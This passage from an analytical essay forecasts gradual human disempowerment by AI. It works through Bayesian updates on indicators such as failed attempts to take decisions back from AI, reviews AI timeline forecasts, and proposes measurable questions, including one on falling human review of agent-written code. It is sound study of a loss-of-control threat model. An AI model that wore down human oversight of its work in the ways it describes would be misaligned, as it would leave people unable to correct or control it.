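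The study provides little direct evidence about institutions, because it covers separate conversations on a consumer product. But Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI competes with people on its own, teams of people and AI will compete with people who work alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their members' values less well, institutions could drift even with a person in every job. To test this, a researcher could ask the clerks in the claims office to decide a set of cases alone and a similar set with the model, then ask them a month later which decisions they would still defend.

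### How far an indicator should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Imagine 100 possible futures, and suppose a forecaster thinks that 20 of them lead to disempowerment, for a starting probability of 20%. She then learns that offices are adding more fixed forms after they buy AI models. Suppose this would happen in 80% of the futures that lead to disempowerment and 60% of the others. The indicator then appears in 16 of the 20 bad futures and 48 of the 80 others, so the new probability is

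16 / (16 + 48) = 25%.

The change is small because the forms would probably have appeared anyway. A better indicator is one that would be surprising if people were keeping their influence. Suppose researchers find that many organizations have tried to take decisions back from AI and failed. If this would happen in 50% of the bad futures and 10% of the others, the probability becomes

10 / (10 + 8) ≈ 56%.

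The second indicator, failed reversals, moves the forecast much further than the forms do, even though it is less likely to appear in a bad future. The size of the shift depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3, for the forms and 0.5 / 0.1, or 5, for the failed reversals.

These inputs are only illustrative. Nobody can estimate them from a sample of past societies that includes some disempowered by AI, because nobody has such a sample. Modest changes to the inputs also change the result a lot. For example, if the forecaster expected failed reversals in 40% of the bad futures and 20% of the others, the same finding would raise her probability to only 33%.

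The direction of the change can also be uncertain. If accommodation mainly shows that institutions still need people, it may be slightly less common in futures where humans are disempowered. If its probability is 0.6 in those futures and 0.7 in the others, seeing it would lower the forecast from 20% to about 18%. A forecaster who can't decide whether accommodation reflects leverage or dependence should barely change the forecast when the count rises.

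Missing evidence also lowers the probability. If the forms don't appear, it falls to 4 / (4 + 32), or 11%. If the failed reversals don't appear, it falls to 10 / (10 + 72), or 12%. So the absence of the forms is slightly more informative than the absence of failed reversals, even though the forms barely change the probability when they appear. These updates are valid only if the search was good enough to find the evidence if it existed.

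A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. Five independent indicators, each as weak as the forms, would together raise a 20% forecast to about 51%. But if llms.txt files, context files, new forms and the rest are all increasing just because more organizations have bought AI, they amount to little more than one indicator, and the forecast should stay near 25%.

### If the limits disappear soon

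Unless they become locked in, the changes institutions make to accommodate a model's limits last only as long as the limits do. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted that many limits would disappear soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

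The forecast rests largely on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of their scenario.

The group's dates have moved a lot. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had given a 50% chance that such an AI researcher would arrive before 2029. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which the two forecasters later revised to about 75%. In the spring, Kokotajlo had already moved his date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project,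 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). These revisions are reasonable responses to new evidence, but they are a reason to plan for several dates, not just 2027. The condition about a slowdown also matters, since Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could produce one.

If the forecast is right, an annual survey that starts in 2027 might record accommodation only once before many of the limits are gone. Researchers would need to collect baseline data now and repeat the measurements every few months. But this short period would include many upgrades, and each would give researchers a chance to see who keeps their job and authority when a limit disappears.

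AI that can replace top researchers wouldn't end all accommodation at once. An insurer may keep using an old model for years. Even an excellent model wouldn't at first know things nobody had recorded, such as that the local garage misdates its invoices. It could probably learn more of them on its own, for instance by phoning the garage, but only if the insurer allowed it to. The remaining accommodation would then depend more on what the model was allowed to do than on what it could do, and people would have lost most of the leverage its mistakes had given them.

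### Three questions to forecast

A forecast question needs a source, a threshold and a date, so that people who disagree about disempowerment can still agree on the answer. The thresholds below are untested judgments.

1. **Will instructions for coding agents shrink as models improve?** Take a random 1,000 context files that existed on July 1, 2026, from the University of Mons's GHAgentFiles dataset, in projects that are still active at the end of 2027. The answer is yes if the median file has at least 25% fewer words on December 31, 2027, according to the projects' public histories on GitHub. A deleted file counts as having no words, and text that moved to another instruction file counts as still there.
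2. **Will people review less of the code in projects that use agents?** The source is GitHub's public record of reviews and comments. Compare 1,000 projects that had a context file on July 1, 2026 with 1,000 equally popular ones that didn't, all with at least three human contributors. For each group, calculate the share of merged pull requests that no person except the submitter reviewed or commented on. The answer is yes if that share rises by at least 10 percentage points more in the first group between the second quarter of 2026 and the fourth quarter of 2027, as measured on January 31, 2028.
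3. **Will consumers account for much less of the US economy?** The source is the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's series on personal consumption as a share of GDP. The answer is yes if the average for 2028 is below 65%, as published on June 30, 2029.

The question about instructions tests whether accommodation is brief. If the answer is yes, that would suggest teams drop their workarounds when they no longer need them, though a vendor's cleanup tool could produce the same result. A no would be weaker evidence of dependence, because teams lose so little by keeping old instructions.

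The question about code review is more directly related to human control. Its main weakness is that a person who approves everything without reading it still counts as a reviewer, so the loss of oversight could be larger than measured. Some projects without a context file also use agents, which would make the difference between the groups look too small.

The question about consumers tests a premise of the wider argument. Kulveit and colleagues say consumer spending is fairly stable at about 70% of US GDP, and they expect people's spending power to fall if AI replaces their labor and governments don't redistribute the gains. But a boom in data-center construction would also lower that percentage, even if households were buying more than ever. Labor's share of GDP, which they say has been near 60% for over a century, would be a more direct test, but their source is an academic dataset released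 only every few years.

Before seeing the answers, each forecaster should write down how likely a yes would be if people were losing their influence, and how likely it would be if they weren't. Someone who chose 0.7 and 0.4 for the question about code review would raise a 20% forecast of disempowerment to about 30% after a yes, and lower it to about 11% after a no. Someone who chose 0.7 for both would learn nothing from either answer, and should look for a different question.
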